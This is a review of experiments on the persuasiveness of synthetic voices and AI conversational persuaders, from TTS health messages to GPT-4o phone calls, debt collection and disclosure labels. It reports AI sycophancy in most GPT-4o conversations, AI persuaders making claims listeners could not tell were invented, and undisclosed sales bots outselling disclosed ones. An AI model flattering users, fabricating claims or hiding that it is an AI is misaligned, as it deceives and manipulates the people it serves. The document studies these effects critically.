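Neural TTS offers enough voices for researchers to choose one that closely resembles a given speaker. For their first experiment on cancer screening, Maxim and colleagues compared a man's recording with 37 male neural voices and picked the closest match in pace, average pitch and pitch variation. For about six and a half minutes, an animated health assistant encouraged viewers to get screened for colorectal cancer and explained how to use a home test. The viewers were Black American adults aged 45 to 75 who were overdue for screening. Afterwards they rated their agreement with three statements, such as "I want to get screened for colon cancer", on a scale from 1 to 5.

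The analysis covered 298 people: 106 heard the human voice, 106 the matched voice, and 86 a version of the matched voice altered to sound more expert. The altered voice was 10 percent faster and 20 percent lower in pitch, and its pitch fell at the end of phrases. People who heard it rated the information as slightly more accurate than those who heard the unaltered version did (4.19 against 4.05), but they were no more likely to say they would get screened. Maxim and colleagues suggest that the message may already have been too effective for better delivery to add much.

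A second experiment used a Black female assistant, the most popular choice in a survey of 317 people. Another 106 participants heard the assistant in either a human voice or a matched synthetic one, and again intentions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Maxim and colleagues also tested whether answers were equal to within 0.2 points on the five-point scale. All six comparisons between the human and matched voices passed, but the method makes this weaker evidence of equality than it seems. It calculates the median difference across all possible pairs of answers, one from each group. On a five-point scale, so many pairs tie that the median can be zero even when one group's answers are somewhat higher. The first confidence interval was less than 0.0001 points wide, which can't reflect the real uncertainty in a study of this size.

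Comparing averages is more realistic. If intentions varied about as much as the accuracy ratings did (a standard deviation of about 1.1), the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the averages would extend about 0.25 points either side of the estimate in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. Neither interval could fit within the margin, even if the averages were identical. Given these results, a large difference between the voices is still unlikely. But neither experiment included a group that received no message, so they can't show how much either voice changed people's intentions.

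### Climate news and opposing effects

A Chinese experiment gives a more precise estimate. In *When Artificial Intelligence Voices Human Concerns* (2023), Ni, Wu and Huang played 397 people a short news report on the dangers of climate change. About half heard a professional newsreader, and the rest heard the synthetic voice built into a Chinese news app. All of them knew whether the speaker was a person or an AI.

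Listeners rated the risk from climate change at an average of 75.9 with the AI voice and 75.5 with the human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their willingness to take actions such as using less plastic averaged 4.07 with the AI voice and 4.04 with the human one, on a scale from 1 to 5. The standardised differences are about 0.03 and 0.05, with 95 percent confidence intervals from roughly −0.15 to 0.25, so a difference much larger than 0.2 is unlikely for this message.

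The totals may be similar because two opposing effects cancelled out. Listeners identified less with the AI speaker, and people who identified less with the speaker saw less risk. But the AI voice also made listeners more nervous and afraid, and more fearful people saw more risk. In Ni and colleagues' statistical model, the two effects on perceived risk were −0.07 and +0.07.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the totals. The researchers randomly assigned the voices but only measured fear and identification, without manipulating them, and someone already worried about the climate might report both more fear and more risk. If the explanation is right, the result should depend on the subject. An unsettling voice may suit a flood warning but would probably not help sell savings accounts.

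### Advice from two synthetic voices

Dubiel and colleagues asked whether some synthetic voices persuade better than others. They trained one voice on recordings of people debating controversial topics and another on audiobooks. Twenty-six people booked four flights each by talking to an assistant that used one of these voices. A hidden researcher controlled its replies. Each time a participant chose between two flights, the assistant mentioned a possible problem with the chosen airline, such as a strike, and suggested reconsidering.

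Participants rated the debating voice as more truthful and more involved, but not more convincing, and they did not follow its advice more often. Each group of 13 people accepted 21 of the 52 suggestions it received, or 40 percent.

Even with identical counts, a study this small has a margin of error of at least 19 percentage points either way. The difference in ratings is also less certain than it appears. The reported effect sizes imply that the researchers analysed 104 questionnaires as if each came from a different person, when 26 people had filled in four each. The experiment also had no human baseline.

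### What a synthetic face adds

A synthetic voice often comes with a synthetic face. In September 2023, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026) tested the two separately by showing 365 Americans one of four versions of a seven-and-a-half-minute lesson about viruses. Some saw the original recording, and others saw it with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The researchers made the synthetic voice by converting the presenter's narration, so it kept his words and much of his delivery.

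Viewers rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" described the video. The average was 6.18 for the original and 5.64 for the version with both a synthetic face and a synthetic voice, a medium-sized difference (d of about 0.5). No other version's score differed significantly from the original's.

The paper's appendix gives p-values for the other two versions, which can be used to estimate the fall in credibility for each, assuming the groups were of equal size.

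| Version | Viewers who said it had been altered | Fall in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | – |
| Synthetic voice only | 32% | about 0.4 |
| Synthetic face only | 42% | about 0.3 |
| Both | 54% | 0.54 |

Adding the face to the synthetic voice lowered credibility by only about another 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Wegmann and colleagues write that visual flaws reduced credibility more than synthetic narration did, but by these estimates the synthetic voice reduced it slightly more. Ratings of how vivid the presenter seemed fell significantly when the face was synthetic, but not when only the voice was.

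Viewers may have given lower credibility scores without doubting the facts, since someone who notices a fake face can reasonably call the video less "authentic" and still believe what it says about measles. People who suspected an alteration tended to give lower scores (a correlation of −0.40), but viewers of all four versions learned roughly the same amount. The lesson was deliberately neutral, so the experiment did not measure changes of opinion.

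In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a mild echo on the original narration did not significantly reduce credibility. That result does not support the theory that people find speech less credible when it is harder to process, although the echo may not have made listening much harder.

### Radio spots and advertisements

The largest recent comparison comes from the radio industry. In May and June 2026, the research company Crowd React Media tested 1,326 weekly radio listeners, according to *Study*, an article in the trade publication Radio Ink. The listeners heard a promotion for a petrol-card giveaway and a Mother's Day reminder, read either by a professional voice actor or by an AI voice, and were not told which. Of those who heard the actor, 59 percent thought the voice was human, compared with 55 percent of those who heard the AI voice.

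The human actor and the AI voice scored within a few points of each other on credibility, authenticity, energy and likability. The first clip appealed to 60 percent of people who heard the actor and 61 percent of those who heard the AI. The only significant difference was that more people found the human version funny (33 percent, compared with 26 percent for the AI).

With about 660 people per voice, the margin of error on a difference in appeal is only about 5 points. But the company asked what listeners thought of the clips, not whether they would enter the giveaway or buy a present, so the study provides little evidence about persuasion. Companies in this field also have commercial reasons to favor either synthetic or human voices. Some broadcasters now use AI presenters, while iHeartMedia promotes its stations as "Guaranteed Human" and cites its own research in support.

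In another industry test, Studio Resonate and CloudArmy played advertisements for invented brands in finance, healthcare and soft drinks. Human voices produced 24 percent more "brand attraction" than synthetic ones, according to ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising*. They matched the voices by gender and ethnicity, but the voices could still have differed greatly in pace and expression. Brand attraction also doesn't measure sales. The two tests used different voices, audiences and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other.

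### Hearing advice instead of reading it

A company whose software gives advice may have only synthetic speech and text to choose from. Synthetic speech did better than text in Bartosiak's experiment, *The effect of presentation format on the persuasiveness of online consumer reviews*. Italian students visited a website for an invented hotel and either read six reviews or heard a synthetic male voice read them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median intention to book was 4.75 among listeners and 3.00 among readers. Median trust in the hotel was 5.0 among listeners and 3.7 among readers. Listeners found the reviews slightly more credible, but that difference was not significant.

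The gap in booking intentions is large (d of about 0.7), but it comes from only 62 people, after 18 others were removed. The researchers excluded listeners who spent less than two and a half minutes on the page and readers who spent less than one and a half. The remaining listeners may therefore have given the hotel more attention than the readers did, which could have made it more appealing regardless of format.

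Much larger experiments found similar results. Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2023), in *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice*, report five online experiments in which 6,103 people followed recommendations more often when they heard them than when they read them. This was true of both human and automated voices. The team's earlier summary, *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (2019), describes an experiment in which 778 people chose between two word games and then had to play the one they had picked. They, too, were more likely to follow advice spoken by an automated voice than written advice.

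Mariadassou and colleagues suggest that people follow spoken advice more than written advice because speech disappears, which creates urgency. When they showed written advice with each word vanishing soon after it appeared, people followed it as often as spoken advice (Reese, 2023, *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*). Seeming human does not explain the advantage. In another experiment from the same summary, 724 people followed spoken recommendations more than handwritten ones, even though they thought the spoken ones came from a less human adviser.

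*Not-so Easy Listening*, which reports fifteen experiments on shopping by voice, offers a different explanation. Spoken options are harder to compare because shoppers must hold them in memory, so shoppers fall back on the recommended item. Vanishing text would create the same difficulty, so the result with vanishing text fits both explanations. But people who feel urgency should decide sooner, and the voice shoppers put off choosing more often than people who read the options. Memory load explains this better, at least when people hear all the options and not just the advice.

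Speech may be more persuasive than text only for simple choices made on the spot. Reese calls the effect in the Stanford experiments small and notes that the messages were short and the choices immediate. In the investment game that used clones of participants' voices, a written promise worked about as well as one in a standard synthetic voice. The Stanford experiments are also weak evidence that human and automated voices are equally persuasive. In one, the automated voice gave recommendations from Google and the human voice gave recommendations from another source, so the voice and the apparent source changed together.

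### Why higher ratings may not bring more persuasion

In several of these experiments, one voice made a better impression without changing more minds.

| Experiment | Impressions | Opinions, intentions or choices |
|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues, 1999 | Human speaker rated higher | No difference detected |
| Stern and colleagues, 2002 | Human speech rated higher | Human speech more persuasive |
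| Do and colleagues | Human voice more trusted than neural TTS | No difference detected |
| Ni and colleagues | Listeners identified more with the human | Nearly equal |
| Maxim and colleagues, altered voice | Information rated more accurate | No gain detected |
| Dubiel and colleagues | Debating voice rated more truthful | Advice followed equally often |

This pattern is common but not universal, and it doesn't show that impressions are irrelevant to persuasion. If a human voice raises ratings of the speaker by 0.5 standard deviations, and those ratings affect opinions with a correlation of 0.3, the voice will change opinions by only 0.15 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.3), assuming it has no other influence. Detecting that would take about 700 people per voice, and none of the persuasion experiments in the table had nearly that many. Researchers would therefore often find a clear difference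 in ratings but not in persuasion, even if a likeable voice did help to persuade.

Small samples may explain most of the pattern, but they do not explain why Ni and colleagues' estimates were so close to zero. People may pay more attention to the argument than to the speaker. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who care about an issue weigh the arguments, while those who don't care rely on easier cues such as the speaker's manner. In *Effects of Voice Characteristics on Attitude Change*, Gelinas-Chebat and Chebat varied the loudness and intonation of a voice and listeners' involvement in the subject. The voice changed attitudes only when involvement was low.

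This theory fits the cancer-screening experiments, whose participants had a personal stake in the message, and the flight-booking task, in which a possible strike was a good reason to switch regardless of who mentioned it. It suggests that the voice should matter most in messages that people barely attend to, such as advertisements playing in the background. But a lively human speaker wouldn't necessarily be more persuasive in those messages. In Gelinas-Chebat and Chebat's experiment, the quieter voice with less intonation was more persuasive, so some synthetic voices might even have an advantage. A better test would pair strong and weak arguments with human and synthetic voices, since listeners who rely on the arguments should respond to their quality in either voice.

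Delivery can also affect people's choices without making the speaker more likeable. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) reports that stressing particular options in synthetic Mandarin speech strongly influenced people's choices.

Ratings may also have little to do with persuasion, since people can enjoy a warm voice without giving its argument more weight. The Stanford participants considered human voices more intelligent than automated ones, yet followed automated speech more often than text. Bartosiak's listeners were much more willing to book the hotel but did not find its reviews significantly more credible.

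Stated intentions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Maxim and colleagues cite a study in which 70.2 percent of people with a strong intention to be screened were later screened. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of conversations with AI, found that effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. In one of its experiments, attitudes changed most where people said they had learned the most (a correlation of 0.85), but changes in behaviour had no such link (−0.16). Two voices could therefore produce the same questionnaire answers but differ in how many people book a screening.

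## Persuasion in live spoken conversation

An AI on the telephone can ask what someone thinks, argue against that view and answer objections, which a recording can't do. But when an AI and a person don't follow the same script, a difference in how persuasive they are may come from the words, the timing or the voice.

### GPT-4o against human speakers

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports an early direct comparison between human speakers and GPT-4o, the model that let ChatGPT take in and produce sound without converting it to text first. More than 3,800 people took part, all from American states where election forecasters considered the Senate race safe. They either listened to an audio clip or held a spoken conversation, and in each format the speaker was either GPT-4o or a person. OpenAI measured how far participants' hypothetical party preferences shifted, immediately afterward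 and again a week later.

| Format | GPT-4o | Human | GPT-4o ÷ human | GPT-4o, a week later | Human, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 6.08 | 7.82 | 0.78 | −0.72 | 1.19 |
| Live conversation | 5.74 | 8.85 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.78 |

GPT-4o's clips had 78 percent of the effect of the human clips (6.08 versus 7.82 percentage points), and its conversations had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with a person (5.74 versus 8.85 points). The human speakers' effect was about one point larger in live conversation than in a clip, while GPT-4o's was slightly smaller.

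OpenAI gives no margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated. Four equal groups would have had about 950 people each. If changes in individual opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about 1.8 points either way. The human lead of 3.1 points in conversation would then be fairly secure, and the lead of 1.7 points for clips would be borderline. There is less support for the claim that live conversation helps people more than it helps an AI. The human lead was 1.4 points larger in conversation than for clips, but the margin on that difference would be about 2.5 points, so it could easily be chance.

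If the pattern is real, slow replies probably don't explain it, because GPT-4o answered in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. OpenAI describes its models as deferential because they let users interrupt and take over at any time. This might explain the pattern, since a speaker who always gives way has fewer chances to press a point. GPT-4o's words may also have been less persuasive. In the recorded-message experiments with a fixed script, human and synthetic voices usually changed opinions by similar amounts, but OpenAI compared GPT-4o with speech that people had produced themselves, so the wording differed as well as the voice.

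After a week, little remained of any of the effects. People who had talked to a human kept about a fifth of the original shift, and those who had talked to GPT-4o kept about a seventh. OpenAI played participants clips of the opposing view to correct what they had heard, but only after the second survey, so the clips did not cause this decline.

OpenAI used thresholds set in advance to rate GPT-4o's voice a low persuasion risk and its writing just inside the medium range. These ratings do not show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing than in speech, because the tests differed. The text test covered abortion, the minimum wage and immigration instead of the party preferences used in the voice test, and it compared GPT-4o's articles and chats with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers overall, though it beat them in three of twelve comparisons.

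### Male and female voices on the phone

A larger experiment varied the sound of the voice in live calls while keeping the AI's instructions the same. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues there and at Purdue University recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. They wanted to know why earlier research had often found women less politically persuasive than men. Listeners might give less weight to a woman's voice, or men and women might argue differently. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that even trained actors struggle to keep their speaking style constant through a live conversation, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations using human speakers.

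Participants first answered three questions about government spending on defence and three about aid to the poor. The researchers randomly assigned them a topic and a male or female voice, balancing the groups by gender and party. The calls lasted two to three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices with various accents, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in a Russian online newspaper. GPT-4o wrote the voices' replies. The AI asked about the participant's position, then gave several arguments for the opposite one.

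On average, people moved towards the position that the AI defended. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no significant difference. With roughly 2,150 people per type of voice, the experiment had 80 percent power to detect a difference as small as d = 0.09, so this null result is far more informative than those from the small studies of recorded messages. Attitudes shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women changed their minds more than men did. Because participants' gender was not randomly assigned, something else that differs between men and women may explain why women shifted more.

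The average might hide a penalty in particular cases. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from the Brigham Young laboratory, reports "important penalties" when female voices were used to argue positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and none for male voices. Век describes the same result as a small drop that was found in an exploratory analysis and needs further testing. The caution seems justified, because even this experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 or more when an effect was limited to some combinations of voice and position.

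Participants knew before the call that they would be talking to an AI, although the caller did not announce it. Differences between the voices therefore can't be due to different beliefs about whether the caller was human. This knowledge also limits the comparison, because a deep voice may carry less authority when listeners know that no man is speaking, although Dolan cites earlier research in which people applied gender stereotypes to chatbots. The experiment had no human callers or written version for comparison, so it can't show how much of the persuasion depended on the AI or whether the voice added anything.

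### Changing opinions without trying to persuade

Busby and colleagues instructed their AI to change people's minds. Most people who talk to a voice assistant have not asked to be persuaded, but the assistant may still favour one side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a bias affects listeners. Before and after the experiment, they asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far).

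Three groups talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes and could interrupt it. In one group, the model had instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough. In another, it had to maintain that feminism had gone too far, and in the third it had no assigned view. None of the instructions told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded a short statement of their own opinions, so that the researchers could separate the model's influence from the effect of thinking about the question.

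| GPT-4o's instructions | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain "not far enough" | −0.96 |
| Maintain "too far" | +0.38 |
| No assigned view | −0.37 |

All three shifts were statistically significant. The two groups with opposing instructions ended up 1.34 points apart, about an eighth of the scale, after conversations that averaged ten minutes. The control group spent less time on the subject, so some of each shift might come from longer reflection. But reflection alone can't explain why people moved in opposite directions depending on what the model argued.

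The shift among people whose model had no assigned view suggests that GPT-4o leaned towards "not far enough" by default. It also argued that side better. In the researchers' coding of the transcripts, it introduced new facts or examples in 98 percent of the "not far enough" conversations and 88 percent of the "too far" ones. When participants disagreed with it, it addressed their reasons 83 percent of the time when defending "not far enough" but only 25 percent when defending "too far", where it more often hedged or changed the subject.

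GPT-4o's default opinions are one possible reason. Another is that its training data may have contained fewer good arguments for the less popular side. Social pressure may also have made some participants reluctant to tell researchers that feminism had gone too far. One experiment on one topic can't separate these explanations.

### Flattery and the feeling of being persuaded

Frantzi and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check GPT-4o's conversations for sycophancy, which they define as protecting a user's self-image by agreeing, or by softening disagreement until it no longer challenges the user. Gemini found sycophancy in 98 percent of conversations where GPT-4o had no assigned view and in 87 percent of those where it had one. Gemini's coding of the transcripts matched a human coder's about 92 percent of the time, averaged across the features checked.

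People in the sycophantic conversations felt more in agreement with the model, enjoyed the conversation more and rated the model 1.70 points more persuasive. Their opinions about feminism did not change more, with an estimated difference of −0.05 points.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks from the estimate alone, because the researchers did not assign flattery at random and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. The 95 percent confidence interval for flattery's effect on opinion runs from roughly −0.54 to 0.44, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the whole shift in the "too far" group. The evidence that flattery made people feel better is stronger, because the differences in how they felt were several times larger than the margins of error.

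Participants rated the model about equally persuasive in all three groups, even though it moved opinions much further in one of them. They were poor judges of how much they had been influenced, and this result does not depend on flattery. A company would therefore learn little by asking customers whether a voice assistant was pushing them towards a view.

Frantzi and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4o's voice with a human speaker or a written version of the conversation, so they can't say whether the voice made GPT-4o more persuasive. They also measured opinions only right after the call, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that much of a change in opinion can disappear within a week.

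### The missing comparisons

An experiment would need three groups to show what a synthetic voice adds in live conversation. One would talk to the AI, another would exchange written messages with the same AI, and a third would talk to a person. None of the main conversation experiments has all three.

| Experiment | AI by voice | AI in writing | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | In a separate test with different questions | Yes, by voice |
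| Busby and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Moore and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, in writing |

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing voice with text. In the study, GPT-5 argued against people's opinions on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Thirty-two people typed their side of the conversation, and 24 spoke and heard the replies in a synthetic voice. In both groups, GPT-5 changed opinions significantly more than it did in control conversations about unrelated topics.

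The study can't show whether voice or text worked better. With 24 people in one group and 32 in the other, it could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.76 or more, close to a large effect. People in the audio group also saw a transcript as they talked, so they could read the arguments as well as hear them. The control group had only nine people, the number left from the comparison's 171 after subtracting these two groups and the 106 people who discussed a personal decision in writing.

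### Written conversations, where AI beats experts

The evidence is much better for written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

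The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win a £1,000 prize. The researchers compared each group's effect with that of friendly AI chats about non-political topics.

| Human persuaders | Human effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
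|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. For the last row, the researchers compared coached debaters with only the AI in the same experiment, so the two numbers don't add up to exactly the same total. None of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

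43 debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

The researchers also limited the AI's speed and message length. Without these limits, it answered in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI waited about as long as a debater and wrote messages of about 55 words, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unlike many of the null results on recorded voices, this one rules out a difference anywhere near as large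 as the original lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across groups of persuaders, the persuasion effect correlated strongly with the number of claims and less strongly with the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

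The tie with the coached debaters does not fit this explanation perfectly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies that the coached debaters made between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Claims may matter less when each message is short, or the debaters may have compensated in another way, such as by choosing arguments that suited the other person.

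In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and talking to a professional canvasser by 6.6 pence. The AI's advantage therefore held for donations as well as stated opinions, though the amount of money was small.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those they could re-survey about their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

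### Whether the written advantage carries over to speech

A spoken AI would probably lose much of this lead because its replies would take too long to say aloud, although no experiment has tested this. In writing, the unrestricted AI produced about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 replies of 294 words each). At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, those would take nearly 13 minutes. In a 14-minute call, that would leave the other person about a minute to speak, and few people would stay on the line.

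Real spoken conversations contain far fewer words. Those in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,310 words in about ten minutes. At that rate, a 14-minute call would contain about 1,770 words from both speakers combined, fewer than the AI alone wrote.

Speech would also help the human. A debater who typed 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, could speak roughly four times as fast. The gap in speed would therefore shrink because the AI would slow down and the human would speed up. Neither could deliver several hundred words at once without the other interrupting or losing track. If the AI's lead in writing comes from the amount of information it supplies, that lead should shrink too.

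Like the restricted AI, a spoken AI keeps its messages short, but it answers immediately, whereas the restricted AI made people wait a minute and a half. The experiment slowed the AI and shortened its messages at the same time, so it can't show which change removed the advantage. A spoken AI can also still draw on a wide range of facts and does not get tired. It might make more claims per minute than a human speaker, even when speaking at the same pace.

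Speaking aloud might add more to a person's persuasiveness than a synthetic voice adds to an AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rapport and personal standing may matter more when people speak or meet face to face. But in one large recent study they cite, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and in another, adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

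In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, GPT-4o was less persuasive than people, which fits the prediction that an AI has no large advantage in speech. This support is weak because newer models may argue better. A version of GPT-4o was also one of several models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in a written experiment, where the AIs as a group were more persuasive than the humans. But the two experiments differed in their instructions, topics and human opponents as well as in whether people spoke or typed. The persuaders in both experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, so neither shows how an AI would do against a trusted friend or doctor.

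### Debt collection

Companies have already replaced human callers with AI, so researchers can test persuasion on people who have something to lose. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, studied telephone calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. These borrowers were hard to persuade because repaying costs them money and benefits the lender.

AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers in both a randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity analysis. Regression discontinuity compares people just on either side of a cut-off that determines how an organisation treats them. People that close to the cut-off should be alike in most other ways, so a jump in repayment there probably comes from the treatment.

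Replacing the AI with human callers six days after the missed payment closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than those called only by humans. The borrowers called first by the AI were also more likely to miss later payments, which could cost the lender more than the original shortfall.

Choi and colleagues suggest that an AI is less able to extract promises that feel binding. A borrower who tells a person "I'll pay on Friday" may feel embarrassed to break the promise, especially if the same person might call back. If that explains the difference in repayment, a more natural voice would help only when borrowers believed that the caller was human or felt some obligation to the AI. If the AI instead argued badly or misunderstood people, better software could fix the problem even if borrowers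 knew they were talking to an AI. The callers in the trial differed in voice, words and reactions all at once, so the results don't show which explanation is right. An earlier experiment with sales calls varied whether customers knew that the caller was an AI.

The AI callers also used older technology. The paper dates from March 2025 and includes results from a year after the calls, so the calls took place by March 2024, before OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice. The results are good evidence that replacing people with the AI callers of that time reduced repayment, but much weaker evidence about a lender that uses a current full-duplex voice model.

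AI callers can make financial sense even if they are less persuasive. A lender that loses $5 on a $500 payment might accept the loss if AI calls are cheap enough, or use AI for the first few days and leave the difficult cases to people. Choi and colleagues' finding about later missed payments weakens the financial case, because some of the cost appears long after the call.

### Job interviews

AI callers did better when the people on the line wanted the conversation to succeed. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment with a recruitment company and about 70,000 job applicants. The jobs were entry-level customer-service positions in the Philippines, advertised in 48 postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). For the interview, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice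 agent called Anna, or a choice between the two.

Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse than human interviewers. In relative terms, its interviews led to 12 percent more job offers than human interviews did, 18 percent more people starting work, and 17 percent more people still employed after 30 days.

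The retention figure covers everyone who applied, so it mostly reflects the larger number of people hired. If 18 percent more people started and 17 percent more were still there a month later, the share of new employees who stayed was almost unchanged. This suggests that the AI did not merely make weak candidates look good, because more of the extra recruits would then probably have left or lost their jobs within the month.

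The AI interviewer had to gather information, not change anyone's mind. In the newest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe AI agents as a way to get information that helps an organisation make decisions. Applicants already wanted the job and had good reason to answer fully, whereas a borrower has good reason to end the call. The interview results therefore don't contradict the debt-collection results, and they are weak evidence that an AI caller could sell something to a reluctant customer.

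AI job interviews show that many people will cooperate with a synthetic voice when something important depends on the conversation. Applicants in the human and AI groups rated the interview and the recruiter's quality about equally, although they found the AI "significantly less natural", according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as from human ones.

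Nearly four in five applicants who could choose their interviewer knowingly picked an AI over a person. The researchers suggest that convenience may be one reason, since applicants could book an AI interview sooner. An applicant may want the earlier appointment without thinking that the AI is fairer or more trustworthy than a person.

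## What changes when listeners are told a voice is synthetic

People who hear a modern synthetic voice often don't know it is synthetic unless they are told. A disclosure label is a spoken or written notice that a voice is synthetic or that the speaker is an AI. In most experiments, these labels lower people's opinion of the source more than they make the message less persuasive. Sales calls are the main exception. In one experiment, purchases fell by about four-fifths when the call opened with a disclosure that the caller was a bot.

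### The same voices with different stated sources

Stern, Mullennix and Yaroslavsky (2006), in *Persuasion and social perception of human vs. synthetic voice*, independently varied the voice (human or synthetic) and its stated source (a person or a computer). The four combinations were a person talking, a person talking through a synthesiser, a computer playing human speech, and a computer talking in a synthetic voice.

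Listeners preferred the human voice overall, but the type of voice had no detectable effect on persuasion. According to Dubiel and colleagues' summary, the preference nearly disappeared when listeners were told that a computer was talking, so they mainly penalised people who used a synthesiser. That fits the group's 2002 experiment, in which an apparent speech disability reduced the synthesiser's disadvantage.

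Labelling a robotic voice as synthetic can help, because the label explains why the voice sounds odd. Modern clones sound natural enough that listeners often assume a person is talking, so a label takes away a belief that may have helped the speaker.

Ratings can also miss the effect of a label. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, had people take part in an online interview for a competitive mock job. Participants could hear the interviewer, which the researchers described as either a human or a computer. Participants reported the same impressions of the interviewer and the same emotions under both labels, but they responded differently to the interviewer during the interview.

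### Sales calls

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, tested disclosure in sales calls where customers could spend real money. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured call from either a human worker or a voice bot. The customers came from a financial-services company, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, 2019). Some customers never learned that the caller was a bot, while others learned it at the start of the conversation, after it ended, or after buying something.

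In sales calls, the undisclosed bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. A one-sentence disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent. If proficient workers made 100 sales, the undisclosed bot would also make about 100, and the disclosed bot would make about 20, slightly fewer than the 25 made by inexperienced workers.

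Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, had much shorter calls, and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Since the bot was the same in every condition, Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to prejudice against machines rather than a fault in the software. Some of that prejudice may have been reasonable, because a customer with an unusual question has reason to doubt that a scripted bot can answer it.

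Later disclosure reduced the loss, as did customers' prior experience with AI. Waiting helps partly because customers who learn the truth after buying can't use it to decide whether to buy, though they might still cancel. A company that judged its disclosure policy by sales alone would therefore favour the policy that gave customers the least useful information.

Late disclosure may also damage trust. In research by the audience-measurement company Edison, some podcast listeners said they would feel "cheated" or "robbed" if a host they had thought was human turned out to be an AI, according to Radio Ink's *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio*. They were imagining the discovery, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would behave.

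### Calls offering work to truck drivers

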